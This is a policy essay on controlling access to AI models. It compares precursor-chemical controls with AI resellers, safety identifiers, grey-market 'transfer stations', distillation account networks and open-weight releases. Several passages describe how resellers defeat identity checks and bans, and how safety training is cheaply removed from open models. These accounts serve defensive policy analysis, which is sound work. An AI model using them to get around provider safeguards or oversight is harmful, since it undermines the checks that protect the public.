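Reporters showed that these controls could do little to stop a small buyer. For Reuters' *We bought what's needed to make millions of fentanyl pills–for $3,600* (2024), three journalists ordered the main ingredients of fentanyl online from Chinese sellers. They obtained 6.6 kg of precursors, along with pill-making equipment, according to the summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Fentanyl Express*. The materials could have produced 3 million pills with a street value of at least $3 million. Johnson (2024), in *$3.6K of Online Orders Is Enough for $3M of Fentanyl*, puts the total cost at $3,607.18, or about an eighth of a cent per pill. The reporters made no fentanyl and had the chemicals safely destroyed.

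Most of the orders described in *We bought everything needed to make fentanyl*, by Tamman, Gottesdiener and Eisenhammer, arrived like ordinary post. One box, half the size of a loaf of bread and labelled "Adapter", reached a reporter in Mexico City with a kilogram of powder inside, enough for 750,000 tablets. Its size and weight were not unusual, so a customs officer would have had to open it to find the powder.

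The reporters couldn't establish where their suppliers operated, or whether they made the chemicals or were only middlemen. According to Longreads' summary, they found only phone numbers for two of the sellers. A regulator who wanted to punish these sellers would have had to start from the same information.

The purchases don't show how much of the fentanyl supply travels this way. A few careful buyers with small orders might succeed where a cartel that needed tons would not, because larger shipments are more exposed. In March 2025, for example, a pre-export notice helped to stop three tons of precursor, more than 400 times the weight of everything Reuters bought. But the notice system depends on exporters telling the authorities what is in a consignment, so it misses precursors shipped under a false label, such as "adapters".

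### Whether tighter supply reduced fentanyl

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that precursor controls have had some effect on fentanyl, even though Reuters bought its chemicals easily. The evidence doesn't settle which controls mattered.

The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reported that the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from 19.5% in 2023 to about 11% in 2024. Half of the pills the agency tested in 2024 contained a potentially lethal dose, down from seven in ten the year before. The agency also reported that many producers in Mexico were having trouble getting key precursors. By official estimates, US deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from about 76,000 to about 48,000 over the same period.

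*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), published in *Science*, argues that a shortage explains part of that fall. It cites the drop in purity and drug users' online posts about a fentanyl "drought". Deaths also fell in Canada, which makes American policy alone a less convincing explanation. The paper suggests that Chinese government action against precursor suppliers may have caused the shortage, but doesn't prove it.

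Other explanations are possible. Overdose antidotes and treatment became easier to get, and many of the people at greatest risk had already died. Dealers can also dilute a drug for reasons other than scarcity.

The UN listings took effect in December 2024 and the shipment was stopped in March 2025, so neither can have started the decline in American deaths, which began in 2023. Reuters' parcel reached Mexico City in October 2023, after the decline had begun, so small orders were still getting through.

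If the shortage was real and precursors were the cause, a control that let parcels through still did some good, probably by making it harder to buy in bulk. That would fit what happened with methamphetamine in 1995, when action against large suppliers worked better than later limits on retail purchases, though its effect was temporary.

### From the model provider to the end user

Access to an AI model can also pass through several businesses. Suppose the homework-help website rents its model through a cloud platform, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft that sells computing power and other firms' models. The chain then looks like this:

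| Business | Whom it deals with | What it can usually see | Whom it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The cloud platform | Depends on its agreement with the platform | The platform's customers, directly or by asking the platform |
| Cloud platform | The homework website | The website's account, payments and use of the model | The website |
| Homework website | The pupil | What the pupil types and does on the site | The pupil |

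The website deals most directly with the pupil but probably has the smallest safety team. The model provider has the most expertise in dangerous uses of its model and knows the least about who is using it.

Anthropic tries to apply its rules even when customers get its models through other companies. Its conditions for Covered Models, including those on retention, apply on other companies' clouds. It doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and since September 2025 it has barred any business that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that business operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore would therefore break the rules whichever seller it bought from.

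The rule is hard to enforce on someone else's platform. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that firms including Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Five ByteDance employees told the Financial Times that the company didn't itself help staff get Claude but would reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions, according to now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude*. To Anthropic, each of these subscriptions would look like an ordinary customer's.

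A cloud platform has a customer's billing address and contract, so it is better placed than Anthropic to ask who owns that customer. But the platform earns money from the sale and may have thousands of business customers with owners in several countries. Anthropic responded to the reports by stepping up its own detection.

### How safety identifiers work

Developers attach safety identifiers to their users' requests, which let OpenAI tell those users apart without knowing who they are. OpenAI advises developers to make each identifier by hashing an email address or account number, which means scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that one user of the homework site has asked about nerve agents six times, but it would have to ask the site for the user's name.

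OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a code after blocking it, so a mistaken block could be a serious problem for an honest user. The developer has to stop a blocked user from opening another account.

Developers don't have to use these codes, but leaving them out puts their whole organisation's access at risk. When a developer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high-risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to the model. OpenAI applies a similar rule to suspicious cybersecurity work, and may temporarily suspend everyone in an organisation that doesn't use codes. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

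The threat of a general suspension gives developers a good reason to adopt the codes. The owner of a homework site would probably spend an afternoon adding them to prevent one pupil's requests from shutting the site for everyone. But the system depends on the developer's honesty, because OpenAI can't tell from a code whether it belongs to one person, fifty people or nobody. The codes also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs unless the developer sends the same one to each.

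### The grey market in model access

Some resellers hide their customers from the provider. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a trade in what Chinese developers call "transfer stations", servers outside China that forward a customer's request to Anthropic as if it were the reseller's own and send back the answer. The customer pays in yuan and never opens an account with Anthropic.

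The customers include professors, students, programmers and companies, and most seem to want help with ordinary work. Sellers advertise publicly. They commonly charge 1 yuan for model use that Anthropic sells for $1, a discount of more than 80%, and some charge as little as a tenth of the official rate.

Nobody has a reliable count of these businesses. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays a report that tens of thousands of such sellers exist nationwide. Both figures are rough, but Anthropic has also found evidence of a large trade. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more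 than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Resellers can charge so little partly because they misuse accounts. Qian reports that they collect free credits meant for new customers, exploit discounts for students and businesses, and split flat-rate subscriptions among many people. Some accounts are opened with stolen payment cards, though she couldn't establish how many. Resellers may also earn money by selling records of their customers' conversations, which would be valuable for training other models. Chinese developers say this happens, but nobody has shown how widespread it is. If they are right, resellers are collecting and selling the kind of records that banks and law firms fought to keep from Anthropic.

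Customers can't be sure of getting the model they paid for, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of three unofficial services, found that they often behaved differently from the official models and, in some cases, showed signs that the seller had substituted another model. Qian cites a result from this research in which a service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official version scored 84%. A hospital programmer who bought that service could unknowingly build a tool on a much worse model than Gemini 2.5.

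### What the resellers defeated

The grey market grew while Anthropic was adding controls. Anthropic already required a foreign phone number and payment card, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Qian found that suppliers could get past this check too, in some cases by recruiting people in poorer countries to complete it. Criminals can later reuse those people's faces and documents to open bank accounts or commit fraud in their names.

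The recruits could also come under suspicion for things they didn't do. If Anthropic reported a dangerous conversation to the police, it might give them the name of someone in Kenya who had sold a selfie for a few dollars, while the person who wrote the messages remained unknown.

Banning accounts does little damage to a large reseller network. Different businesses supply the accounts, run the servers and find the customers, so when a provider closes some accounts, the remaining ones keep working and the closed ones are replaced within hours. Resellers also mix requests from many customers. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks.

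Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing payment methods, timing and other technical traces across accounts. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, but MiniMax had already made over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

When a request sent through a transfer station actually reaches Claude, Anthropic's machines still produce the answer, and a classifier can still block a question about nerve agents, whoever sent it. Qian's claim that the reseller, not the provider, controls the running of the model therefore goes too far in such cases. Resale mainly defeats safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is, such as identity checks, bans, nationality rules and limits per account.

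Vetted accounts are therefore more worrying to resell than ordinary ones. A reseller with access to a vetted cybersecurity account could offer strangers a model with some of its safeguards removed, so the provider would lose the protection of both the vetting and those safeguards. OpenAI limits this risk by tying approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Anyone sharing such an account also has to share the approved customer's identity, which the customer has more reason to protect than a free trial.

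### Resold access in cyberattacks

By autumn 2026 the market was also serving criminals. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

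The agency didn't say in its notice how many attackers used resold access and how many ran open models. This matters because an attacker who loses a reseller could switch to an open model, in which case closing the resellers would achieve little. The agency also said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

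Some attackers use keys stolen from legitimate customers. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found such keys powering a hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The customer is then a victim and may have to pay for the attacker's usage. This problem is easier to fix than resale, because a provider can make a key work only from internet addresses that the customer has listed, as OpenAI already does for GPT-6 Cyber.

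### Passing duties down by contract

The simplest remedy is for each seller to write its duties into its contract with the next seller. The EU's explosives rules include a version of this. A business that supplies a restricted chemical to another must tell it about the restrictions. An AI provider could similarly require developers to send safety identifiers, keep blocked users out and answer urgent questions, and to demand the same of any business that resells their product.

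OpenAI could start by requiring identifiers for products that give individuals access to its riskier models. The burden would fall mainly on small developers and on services that people use without logging in. The homework site, for example, might have to create accounts for children who now visit anonymously, and then protect their data.

A contract helps most with resellers who are careless or don't know what the provider expects. It does nothing about transfer stations, whose operators broke the provider's terms when they opened their accounts.

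### Limiting resale

A provider could go further and forbid anyone to resell plain access to its model without approval, while still letting developers sell products built on it. The homework site offers a narrow service with its own instructions and filters, whereas a reseller of plain access passes on whatever the customer sends.

Such a rule would need an exception for legitimate intermediaries. OpenRouter, for instance, lets developers and researchers use many companies' models through one connection. If approval were slow or expensive, providers might end up with a few large resellers and no small ones. A short list of approved resellers would at least help honest buyers, who now struggle to tell authorised sellers from fraudulent ones.

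Providers can also make resale less profitable. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories it says fraudsters exploited most. Genuine students and new companies must now provide more proof to get a discount.

Reducing demand might work better than any of these measures. *Real Money, Fake Models* attributes the growth of unofficial services to high prices, payment difficulties and regional restrictions. A provider could win back some customers by accepting local payment methods or selling a cheaper plan. But the largest group is in China, which Anthropic excludes for national security reasons. Anthropic would have to drop that policy to win them back, and as long as millions of people want to evade it, resellers will keep offering them access.

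### Audits and test purchases

An auditor could check that a random sample of a reseller's customers exist and do what they claim. If 50 of a reseller's 1,000 customers are front companies, a random sample of 50 customers has a better than 90% chance of including at least one. If there is only one front company, the chance falls to 5%. Audits are therefore a good way to find resellers that don't check their customers, but they would probably miss a single well-disguised attacker.

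They are also intrusive. A software firm may not want to show its customer list to an AI company that could compete for the same customers, and cloud platforms have the same worry. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by reporting only whether the reseller passed, but somebody would have to pay for the audit.

Providers could investigate resellers who would never agree to an audit by making test purchases, as Reuters did. A provider's staff could buy access, send a distinctive but harmless message and search the provider's records for the account that delivered it. They could then look for other accounts that share its payment details or traffic patterns. Each test costs little, though some of the money goes to the seller. However, a network with 20,000 accounts could keep operating after losing a few, and the search fails if the message arrived through a customer whose records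 the provider can't read.

### Liability

Lawmakers could adapt the American rule that punishes chemical sellers who ship an order despite strongly suspecting misuse. An AI reseller would then be liable if it ignored clear signs that a customer was planning serious harm. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue illegal resellers.

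These resellers would be harder to reach because most of them and their customers are in China. Qian reports that the Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, and that small transfer stations usually go unpunished even though Chinese law requires AI services to register. American authorities sometimes charge foreign suppliers, as in DEA's *Chinese National Indicted for Importation of Enough Chemicals to Make Millions* (2024), but an indictment has little effect on someone who never leaves their home country. The reachable parts of the trade are the shell companies that resellers reportedly set up in the United States and elsewhere to sign enterprise agreements.

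Liability could also apply to providers and cloud platforms. If they were responsible for every misuse by a reseller's customers, they would probably drop small and foreign resellers, including many honest ones. A fairer rule would hold them responsible only if they skipped reasonable checks or kept supplying a reseller after clear warnings. Lawmakers would have to define those checks carefully, or companies would collect documents from resellers without reading them.

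When a provider sells through a cloud platform, each company could blame the other for a customer that neither had checked. Their contract should say which company verifies customers, and the other should recheck a sample of those customers. Some customers would then have to answer the same questions twice.

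## Releasing open weights

A provider that discovers a dishonest reseller can at least close its accounts, but a developer that has published a model's weights has no way to cut off access. The developer can't vet the people who download the model or search logs of how they use it. Users can remove the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were soon downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

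The developer of an open model therefore has to do nearly all its safety work before publication. A few measures can still help afterwards, but they depend on other people's cooperation.

### Testing the model after harmful retraining

Most safety tests measure how a model behaves as released. This isn't enough for an open model, because a determined user can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private copies to comply with harmful requests and to get better at biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

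The retrained copies refused almost nothing and kept their general abilities. OpenAI compared them with o3, a hosted model that it had rated below High under its Preparedness Framework. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time. Training on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference to its cybersecurity performance, which stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

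According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach High capability, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI then released the model.

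The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the others. But OpenAI used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a well-funded attacker might have got better results from it.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since run a similar test on its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, checks by four outside organisations and copies of the models that the company trained to comply with harmful requests. The copies gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. The test was narrower than OpenAI's because OpenAI also trained its copies to improve at the dangerous tasks.

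A developer still has to decide what result would stop a release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the limit should be lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because a hosted model's other safeguards absorb some of the risk. They propose three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if users modify the model | Publish the weights |
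| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspend the release and reassess |

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights, wrote the framework together. It gives no test scores that separate the zones, so two developers could reach different decisions about the same model.

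### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A retraining test can stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't make the model any safer. To make it safer, a developer can try to ensure that it never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of this approach, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without the biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

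The researchers first searched for documents containing at least two words from a list of warning terms. One version of their filter removed them all, about 8% of the main training data. Another used a small classifier in the last stage of training to put harmless documents back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The filtered models scored much lower on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance on the harder of two question formats. They did as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then retrained them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as attempts to suppress the knowledge after the initial training.

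Filtering also held up when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary, harmless encyclopedia text. The suppressed knowledge quickly came back in the models that had learned it, but not in the filtered ones. This matters to honest users too, because a hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could otherwise weaken the safeguards by accident.

The filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a web search might. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The provider of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by serving one filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted scientists. Once the weights are public, however, anyone can connect the model to whatever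 library they have.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. One plausible reason is that OpenAI only reduced this material, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. Casper and colleagues caution that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare filters precisely.

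Newer results are encouraging, though they come from small models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also trained the model against that knowledge while it was still learning everything else. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and some current open models have hundreds of billions.

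Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Much dangerous biology depends on particular laboratory findings, which a developer can leave out. Finding a software flaw takes the same general programming skill as repairing one, so a filter that removed the ability to find flaws could ruin the model for programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to training data quality as difficulties.

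### Making later tampering harder

Developers can also train a finished model to resist changes, but this has worked poorly so far. Casper and colleagues report that when independent researchers attack such defences, even the best last for only several hundred steps of retraining. Defences that last longer tend to make the model worse at other things.

Ordinary safety training is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed it from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Tamper resistance is better understood as a way to delay attackers than to stop them. Casper and colleagues warn that even a filter that withstands thousands of training steps may add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack, although the attacker would also have to find suitable training text.

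Few companies have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards into their open-weight models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed seven developers that had released weights, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found no such safeguards in any of the released models.

Some open models rarely refuse harmful requests, so an attacker wouldn't need to tamper with them. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out simulated attacks without refusing, even with its safeguards in place.

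### Delaying the release or opening it in stages

A developer can first offer a model through its own API and publish the weights later. In the meantime, the developer can watch how people misuse the model, and defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses.

Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company had documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.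 Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

The delay helped only those who could act quickly. A project with paid staff might repair a serious flaw in two weeks, while a volunteer project or a hospital with old equipment might need months. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example of staging, but Z.ai helped write their framework, so their assessment isn't independent.

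Thinking Machines proposes more stages. A developer might first give access to vetted defenders, then let customers retrain the model on the developer's own machines, then open a monitored service to the public. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supported continuing. Hosted retraining gives users much of the freedom of an open model, but the developer can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. The company hasn't yet said what evidence would be enough to move to the next stage.

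Developers could also limit who downloads the files. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. This would bring back identity checks, but only for the first recipients. One careless or dishonest recipient could post a copy, and the developer might never find out who did it.

Technical ways to keep control of a downloaded model are not ready. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but this slows every answer, and attackers have reconstructed the missing part in small models. Encryption could let people run a model without letting them read its weights, but it is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading models.

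### Licences and the sites that host the files

A licence can deter companies that have something to lose, but a criminal who has already downloaded the model has no reason to follow the terms. GLM-5.3's licence requires some very large firms to pass a security review by Z.ai before they use the model commercially, as noze's *GLM-5.3* explains. For other users, it works much like an ordinary permissive licence. Licence conditions also get lost when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version, according to Tse and colleagues.

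It is more practical to apply rules to the sites that host the files. Hugging Face and similar platforms could verify the people who upload or download high-risk models, require information about safety tests and remove versions altered for harmful use. These platforms somewhat resemble the online marketplaces that must report suspicious chemical purchases in the EU.

Casper and colleagues report that users have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that platforms struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Researchers can sometimes trace an altered model to its original by comparing their weights, which would help a platform extend a ban to every version of the same model. But a ban doesn't delete the copies people already have, and they can share files directly or through a site in another country.

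The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a company that runs them. That company can log requests, add a classifier and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. Rules for these hosts would therefore restore some control over ordinary users, but not over a criminal group or government agency with its own machines.

### How far open models trail closed ones

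Open models can make controls on closed models less effective. Refusing people access to a hosted model gives little protection against misuse if they can download an equally capable one.

Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at cybersecurity. So does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch's data. The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days that open models took to reach earlier closed models' scores.

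| Estimate | Date | Subject | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Model scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

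The best open models are therefore about three to seven months behind, depending on the subject and the method. The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range. Z.ai's CyberGym result might suggest a smaller gap, but a single test is weaker evidence than an index, and the public version of Fable 5 redirects many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

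AISI based its estimate on 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence, because a model can stall for reasons unrelated to its hacking skill.

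If the pattern holds, people could download a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, between about February and June 2027. Controls on the hosted version give defenders until then to prepare. They can use the time to repair software, especially if the provider gives them early access to the stronger model. A few months is less useful against biological threats, since developing a vaccine or getting laboratories to screen their orders can take much longer.

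The lag could also be longer for the most dangerous abilities. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K3 set a record for open models in the joint British and American tests, but it was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

Once an open model is as capable as the best closed models, determined attackers can switch to it, much as drug traffickers switched to designer precursors. Controls on hosted models still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run an open model, and they limit determined attackers again each time a closed model moves ahead.

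### The case for releasing weights

Open weights allow some research that an API doesn't. Thinking Machines points out that studying weights directly is largely how researchers learned that models' refusals are shallow. Much of the evidence in this section also comes from models that anyone can examine. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims without asking permission.

Open weights give users privacy and independence. A law firm can run an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to negotiate over who stores its prompts. The provider also can't withdraw the model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal.

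Competition from open models also lowers prices. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Defenders with small budgets benefit from the lower prices and can adapt an open model to their own systems. Attackers pay less too, and the UK's cyber agency named cheap open models as one cause of the autumn's attacks.

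Supporters also argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on this argument. It is strong for most models, because withholding a fifth model when four of similar ability are already available would deprive honest users of it and barely hinder an attacker.

### The case against

The main objection is that a release is permanent. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a year after release, the provider of a hosted model can add a safeguard the same day, while the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

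The argument that a release adds little risk also weakens when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose five companies each release a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have raised the score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the increase. The argument does not support releasing the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold either, and that is the release that matters most.

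That threshold may be close. OpenAI was able to release gpt-oss partly because even its hosted o3 was below High. Its Cyber models have since reached or passed that level, and open models have been catching up with closed ones in cybersecurity within about seven months. A developer that repeated OpenAI's 2025 test on a leading open model today might well get a different result.

### Keeping the most capable models off the internet

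Some researchers would use a rule to decide whether a model's weights can be released. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, and MAIAM, dated September 2026, goes further and makes its highest tier "not publicly downloadable". Even vetted organisations could use models in that tier only through a controlled service or agreement, with a record of who did what.

Under this proposal, an independent body would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The model's highest rating would decide its tier. A developer couldn't get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid, and a moderately capable model that acted for long periods without supervision could still end up in the top tier. The main reason for the ban is that a safety test applies only to the version tested. Users can alter a model for very little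 money, and nobody has to test the altered versions before people use them.

The proposal doesn't settle when a model should leave the top tier. It defines that tier partly by whether models are "at or near the frontier" and partly by tests for dangerous abilities. If the frontier mattered most, developers could release a model's weights after a year simply because better models existed, even if it could still help someone make a weapon. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, but it would cover more models every year as developers learned to build capable ones cheaply. Regulators would then need a way to lift the restriction when defences improved, for example after software companies had repaired the flaws that a model could find.

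Toh and Jain, who wrote the proposal, accept that it would concentrate power, that weights would sometimes leak and that some developers would publish anyway. They expect it to make such releases rarer and more expensive, not to end them. How much rarer depends largely on China, where Z.ai and Moonshot build some of the strongest open models. An American or European ban that Chinese developers ignored would mainly remove American and European models from the market. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against it.

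## Comparing uniform and channel-specific safeguards

A ban on publishing a model's weights treats one access channel differently from the rest. Providers and legislators could instead apply the same safeguards in every channel, or base them on who the user is or what the model can do.

### Four policies

Anthropic comes closest to using the same safeguards everywhere. It says its rules for Covered Models, including the 30-day minimum for keeping records, "follow the model" onto every platform that offers it. The best argument for this policy is that it leaves attackers no weaker channel to look for. The provider also doesn't have to guess how people will respond to a difference between channels.

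Even Anthropic makes exceptions for some customers. It offers eligible businesses a temporary zero-retention option and lets some companies that build products on Claude offer the same option to their own business customers. Its classifiers still screen all of this traffic, so only record storage varies by customer. This division is sensible because an attacker can exploit a gap in screening immediately, while a gap in the records mainly makes patterns harder to find.

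OpenAI varies some safeguards by channel, for example by setting different thresholds for acting against accounts in different products. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* traces the idea of fitting controls to the method of release to two researchers. Irene Solaiman described a range of release methods from fully closed to fully open, and Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps a model behind an interface that the developer can monitor and shut off. The argument for varying safeguards by channel is that a provider can see and do different things in each one, so a safeguard that works in an app, such as a break reminder for teenagers, may be impossible elsewhere.

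The third policy bases safeguards on the verified user, whatever the channel. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity works largely this way. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The argument for this policy is that a hospital's security engineer is no more dangerous when she switches from an app to an API, so her permissions should be the same on both. A provider can also give defenders strong tools without making those tools available to everyone.

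This policy favours people who can easily prove who they are. Of the 17 organisations that OpenAI named as early supporters in April 2026, eight were banks or investment firms. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to security work, and the first grants went to four specialist security firms. These credits don't help a small team pass the vetting. Verification also doesn't control who uses models whose weights anyone can download.

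The fourth policy bases safeguards only on capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks in which a model that crosses a danger threshold gets stronger safeguards. Legislators have used the amount of computing in a model's training as a rough substitute for capability, because they can write a number into law and a company can check it before training begins. The best case for this policy is that a model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs no weapons safeguards in any channel, so attention can go to the few models that can.

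These policies overlap. Anthropic combines the first and fourth by applying one set of rules to every model that crosses its threshold. Toh and Jain, who wrote the MAIAM proposal, try to connect capability and access in a formula. They use X for how widely people can get a model, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The permitted X is the largest value that keeps the expected harm, R, within a limit set by a regulator:

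permitted X = max { X : R(C, A, D, K) ≤ R_max }

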